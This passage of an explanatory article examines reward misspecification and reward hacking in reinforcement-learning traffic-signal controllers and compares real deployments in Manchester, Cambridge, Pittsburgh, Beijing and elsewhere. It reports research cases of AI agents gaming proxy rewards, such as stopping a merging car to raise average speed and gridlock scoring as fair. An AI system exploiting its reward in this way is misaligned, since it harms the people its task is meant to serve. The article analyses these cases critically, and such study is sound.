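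Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad, as at the junction where nearly everyone arrives by car. A further theorem gives conditions under which loss is certain. It requires the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ to be compact for every utility level $u$. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below $u$. The compactness condition tends to hold when each attribute matters less the more of it there already is, or takes more and more resources to increase.

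How much harm an omission from the reward can do depends on the design of the signal. If every cycle must include 7 seconds for pedestrians, the harm to them is limited. But many RL controllers have no cycle and can pick any phase at each decision. A minimum green then guarantees only that the pedestrian phase lasts at least 7 seconds once it starts. The controller may never start it, so there is no upper limit on how long pedestrians can wait.

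The model also suggests two remedies. One is to require the optimizer to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy otherwise matches the person's utility. The other is for the person to keep revising the proxy as priorities change, provided the optimizer doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions.

### Goodhart's law

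The omitted-attribute theorem describes the end point of optimization, but optimizing a proxy can do a lot of good before then. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RL, it predicts that as training increases the proxy, the true objective will rise for a while and then fall.

At a junction, the controller can at first cut green that nobody is using, such as the end of a side-street phase after the last car has gone. This also helps pedestrians, because their turn comes sooner. Once that unused green is gone, the controller can help vehicles further only by taking green from someone else.

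In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small artificial decision problems, gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more, and optimized each proxy progressively harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the problems and proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often the same decline would occur with traffic signals, but it suggests that the decline is neither rare nor inevitable.

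The drop was smaller for agents that discount future rewards heavily, but a traffic signal agent that does so can also leave a lone car at a red light indefinitely.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy $\pi'$ above another policy $\pi$ when the true reward ranks $\pi$ higher. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, a plan with a higher proxy reward is never worse under the true reward. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues conclude that leaving things out is safe as long as they together matter less than any single thing the reward includes.

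Leaving out pedestrians would rarely pass that test, because all their waiting together would have to matter less than the smallest improvement in vehicle delay that the controller can make. When Skalse and colleagues allow every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal.

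### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights.** The reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A signal reward that counts a full bus as one vehicle has this fault if the city cares about people's time.
- **Wrong measure.** The reward uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error.
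- **Wrong scope.** The reward measures the right quantity in too small an area or over too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

A reward that leaves out pedestrians fits more than one of these descriptions, because it gives their time a weight of zero and its scope covers only the road. The labels are still useful because they suggest different repairs: new weights, a different measurement or more detectors.

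### The car that stopped merging

Pan and colleagues then trained agents on faulty rewards. Their traffic experiments used Flow, a simulator built on SUMO. The agents drove cars rather than setting signals. Each policy controlled the acceleration of one or a few cars among simulated human drivers, on a highway with a merging ramp or on a road that narrowed from four lanes to one. The true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. The researchers tried four faulty versions of that objective with neural networks of very different sizes.

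| Faulty reward | Kind of error | Did the true objective fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

With average speed as the reward, smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp and left it there, which can give a higher average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway at 25 meters per second and one is on the ramp. If merging slows all ten to 22, the average is 22. If the tenth car stops and the others keep going at 25, the average is 22.5, even though the person in the tenth car never gets home.

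The behavior changed at a particular network size, where the true objective dropped sharply. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, and each of their detectors scored close to chance on at least one task.

These experiments show that the failure can happen in traffic, but the rewards were designed to be faulty. The study tested nine such rewards across simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game, and only five lowered the true objective.

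The same loophole exists for signals. Holding one car at red so that a stream of others doesn't slow down can raise the average speed. Speed-based rewards still did well at the Manchester junction, but the waits measured there were averages, which can be low even if a few cars wait a very long time.

### Comparing a policy with what came before

According to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, the definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues is too strict to be practical, because almost every proxy fails it. Their own definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy did:

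$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $J$ is the average discounted reward that a policy collects, and $R$ is the true reward. Under this definition, a mediocre result isn't hacking, and neither is a bad result from a reward that never tracked the goal.

Average speed fits the definition well. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down when a car stops on a ramp indefinitely, which human drivers almost never do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize policies for straying into situations that are rare under the base policy:

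$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

$\tilde R$ is the proxy, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the base policy. $\mu$ is how often a policy reaches each combination of situation and action. $\chi^2$ measures how far a policy's $\mu$ differs from the base policy's, giving especially heavy weight to combinations the base policy rarely reaches. The penalty gets smaller as the correlation gets closer to 1.

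On the merging task, the human-like base policy had a true score of −2.28 (in thousands, where closer to zero is better). Training on average speed alone gave −57.38. Adding the penalty gave −1.15, close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward. However, the −1.15 is for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and they needed the true reward to identify it, so a designer who lacks the true reward can't tune the penalty that way.

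Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst case so that they don't have to rely on the true reward. For each candidate policy, they calculate the most damaging true reward that would still have correlation $r$ with the proxy, and they train the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. On the merging task and several others, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. Someone still has to choose $r$, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to do so.

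One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did well when the designers had listed the right features, but performed worse when the evaluation included features absent from training. The general version, which doesn't make that assumption, performed only slightly worse in that case.

A more direct approach is to find the loopholes and forbid them, though this works only for loopholes someone has already noticed. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a simple cleaning task found two ways to raise its reward without doing the job. Adding a penalty for those two behaviors eliminated them from the final policy and restored much of the agent's performance on the actual task.

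For signals, the natural base policy is the timing plan already on the street. Staying close to it would rule out strategies such as never serving the pedestrian phase, if the old plan served it regularly. SCOOT's small adjustments are a similar safeguard. But harm is then judged against the old plan. If that plan already made pedestrians wait two minutes, a learned policy that does the same isn't hacking its reward by that standard, and a penalty for departing from the plan would help preserve the long wait.

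### Does the argument hold for signals?

The closest test on signal controllers is *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). They trained two RL controllers, a deep Q-network and PressLight, with their usual rewards in the CityFlow simulator. They then tested the controllers in SUMO, which stood in for the real street, and scored them on objectives they had not been trained on. One objective gave most weight to carbon dioxide emissions, another to near-collisions between cars following one another, and another to fairness between approaches. The tests covered ten road networks and included only vehicles.

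On every network, the controllers performed worse than one trained directly on the hidden objective. This supports the argument, but they also performed worse when the hidden objective contained only queues, delay and waiting, so omission can't explain the whole difference. The results also don't establish reward hacking in the sense that Laidlaw and colleagues use, because a controller can perform worse than the best available one without making a street worse than it was under its old signals.

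Al Rafi and colleagues ran into an exploit while designing their fairness objective. They defined unfairness as the largest difference in the number of vehicles served between any two approaches with vehicles waiting, and combined it with a penalty for queues. In gridlock, hardly any vehicles get through from any direction, so the difference is close to zero, and a gridlocked policy scored better than one that shared green time fairly. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time. The original objective left out no group of drivers, but its measure of unfairness was also low when everyone was stuck.

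Several objections remain to applying the general argument to signals.

**A signal has few possible actions.** A junction with two phases can only keep the current phase or change it, which leaves far less room for surprises than driving a car does. Pan and colleagues found some support for this when they let their simulated cars choose acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. Even so, with a decision every ten seconds, a signal's two actions allow more than $10^{108}$ sequences in an hour, including one that never gives the side street a green light.

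The objection is much stronger for SCATS, which uses a stored set of splits. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists. The chosen proxy may still be hackable, but an engineer with a dozen plans can check by comparing them all.

**Vehicles and pedestrians don't always compete for green time.** The omitted-attribute theorem assumes that reducing any one attribute always allows more of any other. But at many junctions, pedestrians cross alongside traffic going the same way, so a longer green for those vehicles can also give pedestrians longer to cross. The theorem also assumes that the proxy always increases with more of what it measures. Once a queue has cleared and the road is empty, extra green doesn't reduce vehicle delay, so the reward doesn't favor taking that time from pedestrians or giving it to them. The incentive to cut pedestrians'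 green time should therefore be strongest in heavy traffic and where pedestrians have their own phase.

**A good proxy can improve things it doesn't measure.** Shorter cycles and less wasted green help nearly everyone. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) compared 30 rewards in simulation, and those based on speed gave the lowest waits for vehicles and pedestrians together. A city replacing a badly outdated plan may well see all its measures improve at first. Goodhart's law predicts such early gains, so they don't show that further optimization will be harmless.

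**Many omissions are policy choices.** A city may openly prioritize through traffic on a certain road. A controller that makes pedestrians wait there is following the city's policy rather than exploiting a flaw in the reward.

### Hacking, policy or error

It is often hard to tell whether an omission was a choice, since researchers and their tools may have made it before any city was involved. Wei and colleagues say the ultimate objective of signal control is to minimize the travel time of all vehicles. A controller could achieve this perfectly, with a reward that matched the goal, and still leave pedestrians waiting at the crossing. *C²T* (2026) describes the usual pressure reward as a handcrafted stand-in for congestion that covers only short-term efficiency. CityFlow has no emissions model, so researchers who train a controller in it can't include measured emissions in the reward, whatever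 the city's priorities.

Writers use the word "hacking" for different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it wherever the proxy greatly overstates the true reward for even one action in one situation, which could include a loophole that no trained policy ever uses. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories, ranging from following the letter of a specification to interfering with the mechanism that issues rewards. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues is the most practical for traffic signals because a city nearly always has an old timing plan to compare against, though the city still has to say what its goal was.

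| | Controller's own reward, against the old plan | City's stated goal, against the old plan | Who or what has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Better | Worse | The reward, or the limits on the controller |
| Value judgment | Better | Better, at a cost to people the goal ranks lower | The city's priorities, if residents object |
| Plain error | Usually worse | Worse | The detectors, the code or the training |

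If a city has never stated a goal for pedestrians, a long wait at the crossing doesn't fit any row of the table. Engineers can't resolve that by inspecting the controller, because the city hasn't decided how much the wait matters.

Incomplete sensor data can do more damage than a flawed reward. Al Rafi and colleagues trained a controller for a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, with a view of the entire approach, and average travel time in the training simulator was 118 seconds. When they tested it with detectors that covered only the last 100 meters before the stop line, average travel time rose to 2,333 seconds, compared with 183 seconds under a fixed-time plan. The reward had not changed. Training the controller with randomly degraded detectors reduced average travel time to about 139 seconds.

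## Which learning and adaptive systems run on real streets

Most RL signal controllers have run only in simulators. Cities are installing a growing number of signals that vendors call AI, but the term can mean a learned policy that changes the lights itself, a program that plans ahead without learning, or software that suggests timings to an engineer. A policy trained by RL may have found unforeseen ways to score well. A planning program can also neglect whatever its objective omits, but engineers can read how it chooses. When software only suggests timings, engineers can reject the ones they don't like.

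### VivaCity in Manchester and Cambridge

The clearest case of RL in live control is a British system from VivaCity, which makes camera sensors that distinguish nine types of road user. VivaCity described the system in 2021 in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. Past sensor data calibrate a simulation of the junctions, RL trains a policy in that simulation, and the policy then controls the real signals using live data from the same sensors.

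VivaCity worked with Transport for Greater Manchester, the local transport authority, and first controlled three neighboring junctions separately. It then used a single policy to control five junctions on a main road along the border of Manchester and Salford. At one Manchester junction, the system ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring in an A/B test against another form of control. VivaCity's staff received automatic alerts when something went wrong.

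In simulation, the learned policy cut average waiting by 45% across six junctions, compared with actuated control. In early street results, journeys on key routes were 30% shorter. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government digital program, later gave the figure that people usually quote, a 23% reduction in journey times at one junction in Salford in 2021. The Greater Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years, and neither account gives an average for all 15.

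Cambridge was a harder test. Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot*, a presentation from July 2021, set out a 12-month trial at one junction that ran on MOVA and at others around Hills Road that ran on SCOOT. Moving the system to the MOVA junction was expected to take three months of data collection and simulation after the sensors were installed. VivaCity's chief executive said journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a "top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system".

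Matching MOVA is a respectable result, because British engineers have been refining that system since the 1980s. But a match also means RL saved drivers little or no time at a junction where the existing control already worked well.

Other RL projects are better known for plans or simulations than for street results. The gains reported for Toronto's MARLIN, the system in the 2013 study of 59 junctions, came from a model of the city's downtown. In the German town of Lemgo, the KI4LSA project aimed to reduce stop-and-go traffic by switching signals predictively, according to Fraunhofer's *traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*. The city and the state road authority were associated partners.

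### How Traffic-R1 learned

Traffic-R1 is a small language model (three billion parameters) that takes a written description of the queues at a junction and generates reasoning in words, followed by a choice of signal phase. Zou, Yang and colleagues (*Traffic-R1*, 2025) trained it in two stages with different rewards.

In the first stage, Traffic-R1 trained on a set of 3,000 situations, each with an approved phase, that eleven traffic control experts helped to build. For each situation, an existing model suggested a phase, the SUMO simulator checked its effect, and two experts accepted or corrected the suggestion. Traffic-R1 received a reward of 1 for naming exactly the approved phase and 0 otherwise, plus a weighted score for formatting its answer correctly.

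In the second stage, the model controlled a simulated grid of 16 junctions in CityFlow. The reward came from average queue length and waiting time over a whole run, and every decision in the run received an equal share:

$$r_t = \frac{R_{\text{traj}}}{T}$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ is the reward for the run and $T$ is the number of decisions in it. Training compares each result with the average of a group of $k$ alternatives,

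$$A^{(j)} = r^{(j)} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k} r^{(l)}$$

and makes decisions more likely if $A$ is positive. A poor decision in a good run therefore gets credit it didn't earn, and only many repeated runs can average this out.

Engineers know where the schools and busy crossings are, so their judgment could in principle account for things that a queue count omits. But the descriptions used in training listed only vehicles, lane by lane, and the field for incidents stayed empty, so the model could learn from the experts which queue to serve but not when to stop traffic for pedestrians.

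Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 on five sets of simulated traffic from Jinan and Hangzhou that it had not trained on. Its average travel times were 1.5 to 7.3% shorter than under max-pressure control, which needs no training. On the first Jinan set, trips averaged 270 seconds under Traffic-R1, 274 under max-pressure and 453 under a fixed plan.

The comparison with other RL controllers is less trustworthy. Zou and colleagues report travel times for these controllers both when trained on the test traffic and when trained elsewhere. For three of the controllers, the two figures differ by an exact multiple of ten seconds on all five sets of traffic, such as 272.44 and 472.44. Separate simulation runs would almost never produce this pattern. Advanced-CoLight, when trained on the test traffic, also has shorter travel times than Traffic-R1 on three of the five sets, although Zou and colleagues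 write that Traffic-R1 beats every controller trained that way.

### Simulated emergencies

Zou and colleagues also ran two tests of how the model handles emergencies, neither on the street. In one, they used traffic department records to write 200 short descriptions of incidents, and counted the signal phase that traffic managers had chosen as the right answer. Traffic-R1 chose the same phase 85% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two general-purpose language models, both more than twenty times larger, scored 88% and 93%.

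A system that agrees with the records may still handle an emergency badly. The recorded answer gives the green light to the eastbound road when an accident is holding up traffic there, but to the cross street when vehicles have spun out in the westbound lane. Both choices may have been sensible on the day, but a one-line description doesn't include enough detail to explain why.

In the other test, Zou and colleagues turned 5% of the vehicles in a Hangzhou simulation into emergency vehicles. Their trips averaged 216 seconds under Traffic-R1 and 288 under max-pressure control, with waits of 8 and 22 seconds. Max-pressure is a weak baseline here because it doesn't distinguish emergency vehicles from other traffic. Under the best of the larger language models, which had the same information about approaching emergency vehicles as Traffic-R1, the trips averaged 223 seconds.

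### Traffic-R1 on the street

The street trial took place at ten connected junctions in the commercial center of a large Chinese city that the researchers don't name. About 55,000 vehicles a day use the network. Cameras and radar count the vehicles, and software turns the counts into text for the model.

Traffic-R1 was trained with RL, but unlike the controllers in the simulation studies, it doesn't normally run the lights. Zou and colleagues write that fully automatic control is infeasible because of regulation and safety requirements. A separate forecasting program uses 30 days of traffic data to predict the next day's flows. Traffic-R1 then drafts a timing plan for those flows, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan before it goes into use. The model makes live changes only during incidents, under expert supervision. The city also requires a pedestrian phase during the morning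 and evening peaks, regardless of its effect on queues.

For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by its operators. The researchers recorded weekday evenings from 4 to 7:30 p.m.

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 |
| Staff hours per day | More than 2 | More than 0.5 |

Alternating weeks is a better design than a single before-and-after comparison, because a gradual change in traffic affects both systems. But each system ran for only three weeks, or at most 15 evenings, and the paper doesn't report how much queues varied from one evening to the next. Some of the 9% difference in the average queue could be chance. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of over 5%. The saving in staff time is much larger and may be what persuades a city to adopt the system.

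Zou and colleagues report that the model needs every observation as structured text, and that details can get lost in the conversion. Restrictions from the traffic authorities also kept them from studying how often the model outputs made-up information and what drivers think of it.

### How Surtrac schedules a junction

Pittsburgh's Surtrac adapts traffic signals by planning and doesn't learn, though it often appears in articles about AI traffic lights. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed it at nine junctions in the East Liberty neighborhood in June 2012. Xie, Smith and colleagues explain how it works in *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (2013).

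1. Cameras detect vehicles at the stop line and further upstream. The software gathers vehicles that are close together into groups, and records each group's size, arrival time and departure time.
2. The scheduler considers the orders in which the groups could go through the junction. A group can't overtake an earlier one on the same approach.
3. It picks the order with the least total delay to vehicles, allowing for intergreens and other timing limits.
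4. It tells neighboring junctions which vehicles it expects to send them, so that they can plan for traffic their own detectors can't yet see.
5. It keeps repeating the calculation with new data, so the signal often carries out only the beginning of a schedule.

Suppose the north–south light is green and the six cars waiting there need 12 seconds to clear. Three cars waiting on the east–west street need 6 seconds. Eight more north–south cars will arrive in 20 seconds and need 16 seconds to clear. Each switch between streets requires a 5-second intergreen. If each car's delay is counted until its group starts to move, the three possible orders for serving the groups compare as follows.

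| Order | Delay to the six | Delay to the three | Delay to the eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, eight, three | 0 | 123 | 0 | 123 |
| Six, three, eight | 0 | 51 | 64 | 115 |
| Three, six, eight | 96 | 15 | 64 | 175 |

The scheduler would let the three cars go between the two north–south groups. If the arriving group had 15 cars instead of eight, the scheduler would hold the north–south green, and the three drivers would wait 55 seconds. Like an RL controller with a delay reward, Surtrac can make a few drivers wait to reduce delay for many, but anyone with the data can repeat Surtrac's calculation.

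Ten groups of vehicles on each of two streets can cross an intersection in 184,756 orders. Surtrac avoids checking every order separately by using dynamic programming, which builds good long schedules out of good short ones.

Travel time was 26% lower and waiting time 41% lower under Surtrac than under the old signals, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements*. Test cars drove the 12 busiest routes through the area in March 2012, under the old signals, and again in June, under Surtrac. The old signals used actuated control, coordinated between junctions for much of the day, which made them a more demanding comparison than a plain fixed-time plan. Traffic was also about 5% heavier in June, which should have counted against Surtrac.

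With Surtrac, travel time fell by 33% at midday, 23% in the evening rush and 18% later in the evening. Some routes got slower at some times of day, mostly ones that the old peak plans had favored. So Surtrac was partly moving green time from those drivers to others, which an overall average hides.

### What Beijing installed in 2026

Beijing has several systems from different suppliers, and the published descriptions of them don't mention RL.

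The company ZKBRAIN supplies a system that controls 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), cameras track the vehicles while a large AI model analyzes flows, queues and congestion and generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) reports that the system can extend a green by 1 to 15 seconds when the junction is congested. Generating many plans and choosing the best doesn't require RL, though the developers could have used RL to train some component. Average speed rose by about 21% at 13 of the junctions.

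Since June, a system that the press calls "AI traffic police" has taken control of 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five software agents from China TransInfo that coordinate, diagnose problems, optimize timings, send them to the signals and evaluate the results. The system reviews all its junctions every 15 to 20 minutes, whereas officers used to check reports one junction at a time.

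The newspaper's headline says that waits at red lights on Chaoyang Road have halved. Outside rush hour, a driver making a round trip through all 58 signals now stops seven or eight times, down from 18 or 19. But the article also reports a much smaller drop of 25% in stops on main roads once the system began setting green waves.

The largest Beijing system covers more than 400 junctions in Tongzhou district. *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a summary from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes adaptive control that changes with the time of day. Junctions adjust individually when traffic is light, form green waves as it builds, and coordinate across the whole area at peak hours, when the system also directs some traffic around the edges.

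For the Tongzhou system, ITU reports a 15.6% rise in average speed and a 32.5% fall in average travel time on major roads. These figures seem inconsistent, because driving 15.6% faster over the same distance saves only 13.5% of the time. They may cover different roads or hours, or use different kinds of average. The Pittsburgh figures are consistent, since a 34% rise in speed implies a 25% fall in travel time and the test cars recorded a 26% fall. ITU also warns that incomplete or inaccurate data and unusual conditions still limit the Tongzhou system.

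### Software that advises engineers

In November 2026 the navigation app Amap launched what it calls cloud-controlled traffic lights at nearly 100 Beijing junctions. Amap only suggests timings to the traffic police, who apply them. Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026) explains that the system needs no new cameras because it estimates traffic from people using the app. The estimates improve as more people navigate with the app, but they include no data from people who aren't using it.

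People's Daily Online's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) illustrates the calculation with a 100-second cycle, in which two streets with equal traffic get 50 seconds of green each, while an eight-to-two split gives them 80 and 20. Engineers have long used the same proportional rule with Webster's formula. Amap adds fresh data, with new suggestions about every 15 minutes outside peak hours and more often during them.

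Vehicles at these junctions spent 19.4% less time stopped on average. At one junction, reallocating the existing green time cut stopped time by 23%. At another, stopped time fell by 29% after southbound traffic got a separate phase. An engineer could have added that phase without AI, though the app's data may have shown where it was worth adding.

Google's Green Light is advisory too. It uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest changes to existing timings, and city engineers decide whether to make them.

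Hangzhou's City Brain is harder to classify because it is a broad platform for traffic data as well as signal control. In slides presenting IntelliLight, Wei and colleagues used the city's data to argue that signals needed improving. They reported that traffic on major roads averaged 28 km/h at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday in March 2018, rather than the 40 to 45 km/h they would have expected at that hour. We can't judge from one night's speeds whether City Brain had helped.

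### Moreton Bay's one-junction trial

In July 2026 the City of Moreton Bay, a council in Queensland, Australia, announced a pilot of a new signal controller at a single junction in Petrie. According to its announcement, *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), the controller will manage each movement separately instead of choosing from preset phases, so it can combine any movements that don't conflict. The council mentions AI and "advanced algorithms" but not RL.

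McKimm reports in *Australia’s First AI Traffic Light Trial Launches to Cut Red-Light Wait Times* that the Petrie trial has a budget of $170,000, uses equipment from the Austrian company SWARCO and is due to run from September 2026 to 2029. McKimm also reports a projected cut in idling of up to 40%, "based on benchmarks". The only matching benchmark in the article is Surtrac's result in Pittsburgh, which came from a different kind of system on a busy street grid, while the Petrie junction is quiet and away from the main routes.

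The council is also shortening the intergreens at the junction, and says it is keeping safe margins. That would reduce waiting under any controller, so a before-and-after comparison won't show how much of any improvement came from the new software unless the council also tests the old control with the shorter intergreens.

### From simulator to street

A simulator normally gives the controller the position of every car. On the street, the controller has to estimate queues from detector counts, usually by adding the cars that arrive and subtracting those that leave, so small errors build up. If an upstream detector misses one car in 20 on an approach with 600 cars an hour, the estimated queue will be 30 cars too short after an hour.

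Xie and colleagues had trouble estimating queues in Pittsburgh. In heavy traffic, the video detectors had difficulty detecting the gaps between vehicles, and some cars came out of side streets between the detectors. Overestimating a queue wastes only a few seconds of green, but underestimating it leaves uncounted cars behind. The researchers added corrections that reset the estimate to zero when the stop line stays clear during a green, and to the road's full capacity when the detectors stay covered during a red.

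Bad data can degrade an RL policy's performance more than a planner's, because engineers can't simply add a correction for it to the rule inside a neural network. They can clean up the policy's inputs or train it with degraded detectors, as Al Rafi and colleagues did in simulation.

In East Liberty, lanes were also blocked by buses stopping near the junction, trucks turning slowly and parked cars, which sometimes held up a queue while its light was green. A simulator includes such events only if someone adds them.

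Traffic itself also changes. When a bridge near the Pittsburgh site closed for most of 2013, daily traffic at the central junction rose by about 19%, and one movement grew by 48%. Surtrac kept working because it recalculates its schedule from the traffic that arrives. A learned policy responds to each situation the same way until someone retrains it. Kwesiga and colleagues found in simulation that training on varied traffic helps, but their tests can't show how well a policy would handle a real bridge closure.

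Finally, real streets have rules that a simulation may leave out. The version of Traffic-R1 trained on the grid chose among four vehicle phases, while the deployment in a real city added a compulsory pedestrian phase and human approval. Both restrict what the policy can do to shorten queues, so any simulated gain that depended on that freedom will be smaller on the street.

VivaCity's figures fall from 45% in simulation to 30% in early street results and 23% at the Salford junction. A decline is expected, but these figures can't show how large the gap between simulation and the street is, because they come from different junctions and the first is for waiting time while the others are for journey time.

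### What the gains depend on

A percentage improvement depends as much on the old signals as on the new ones. Suppose cars at a junction lose an average of 60 seconds under an outdated plan, 48 under a recently updated plan and 40 under well-tuned actuated control. A new controller that brings the average down to 38 seconds reduces delay by 37%, 21% or 5%, depending on which of the three it is compared with.

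| System | Compared with | Headline result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongzhou | Isolated fixed-time signals | Travel time down 32.5% | Not stated |
| Haidian | Fixed-time signals | Speed up 21% | Not stated |
| Amap | Mostly preset plans | Stopped time down 19.4% | Not stated |
| Chaoyang | Not stated | Delay down at least 15% on average at main junctions | Not stated |
| Surtrac | Actuated control, mostly coordinated | Travel time down 26% | The developers |
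| Traffic-R1 | Manual control | Average queue down 9% | The developers |
| VivaCity, Salford | Not stated | Journey time down 23% | Not stated |
| VivaCity, Cambridge | Recalibrated MOVA | Similar journey times | VivaCity and its public partners |

The measures differ too much to rank these systems. Results can also depend heavily on what a system is compared with. VivaCity's RL system made a large difference in Salford but almost none to drivers in Cambridge, where engineers had just retuned the rival system.

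VivaCity, which has a commercial interest in the claim, wrote in 2021 that SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30% as it ages and that many authorities can't afford to recalibrate it. If an aging system does cause 30% more delay than it did when new, recalibrating it would cut delay by 23% without any learning. For a city that was never going to pay for recalibration, the neglected system is still the right baseline for measuring how much drivers gain from an RL system. But to find out whether the learning helped, the city would need to compare the RL system with a well-maintained alternative.

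New sensors also make it harder to tell how much the learning helps, because they usually arrive with the new software, and a better view of the junction could improve almost any controller. In Cambridge, VivaCity first ran one site on its new camera sensors with Max Occupancy, a simple rule that doesn't use AI. Comparing that rule with the RL policy at the same site would separate the effect of the learning from that of the cameras.

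### Measuring what the system was built to improve

Many of these evaluations also measure what the system optimizes, or something very close to it. Traffic-R1's training rewarded short queues and little waiting, and its street trial measured queues and staff hours. Surtrac minimizes delay to vehicles, and the researchers evaluated it by driving cars through the area. According to McKimm, the planned measures in Petrie are traffic flow, idling and emissions, although the new sensors will be able to recognize pedestrians and cyclists.

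Such tests are necessary because a controller that shortens queues in a simulator may not do so on the street. But they can't detect the harm an incomplete reward would cause. If Traffic-R1 had shortened queues by making people wait longer to cross, its published results would look the same. A test car in Pittsburgh would likewise have recorded a faster trip whether or not someone had a long wait at the curb. After watching the system run, Xie and colleagues came to see long pedestrian waits as a problem and proposed changes to limit them.

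Greater Cambridge Partnership planned to record a wider set of measures in the Cambridge pilot, covering average waits for pedestrians and cyclists and journey times for buses and general traffic. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that the system brought "significant benefits for active travel" (walking and cycling) but doesn't say how much time anyone saved.

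## Pedestrians and cyclists

At most signals, the only information about people on foot comes from a push button. A press shows that someone wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting. Detectors can measure a queue of thirty cars, but a reward calculated from button presses can't give thirty children waiting outside a school more weight than one person walking a dog.

### Counting people at the curb

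At the Minneapolis junctions in *Passive Pedestrian Detection Analysis* (2024), a study by Minnesota's transportation department, between 55% and 82% of people who wanted to cross pressed the button. Some of the others probably still got a walk signal because someone next to them had pressed it, but the button data don't record them.

Button presses are more useful when added up over time. In *Active Transportation Counts from Existing On-Street Signal and Detection Infrastructure* (2024), Kothuri, Singleton and colleagues compared presses at 65 junctions in Oregon with video of more than 34,000 people. After they removed repeat presses within 15 seconds, their hourly pedestrian estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the true counts. These estimates are accurate enough to help a city decide which crossings need more time, but they don't help a controller that has to choose a phase now and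 needs to know how many people are at the curb.

Cameras and thermal sensors can supply that number, but their accuracy varies. MnDOT tested five commercial systems, which correctly detected between 23% and 83% of pedestrians. None met the department's pass mark, even after the vendors updated them. Accuracy was higher in Florida field tests, reaching 94% at signalized junctions, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Automatic Pedestrian Detection Technology Can Successfully Detect Pedestrians* (2021).

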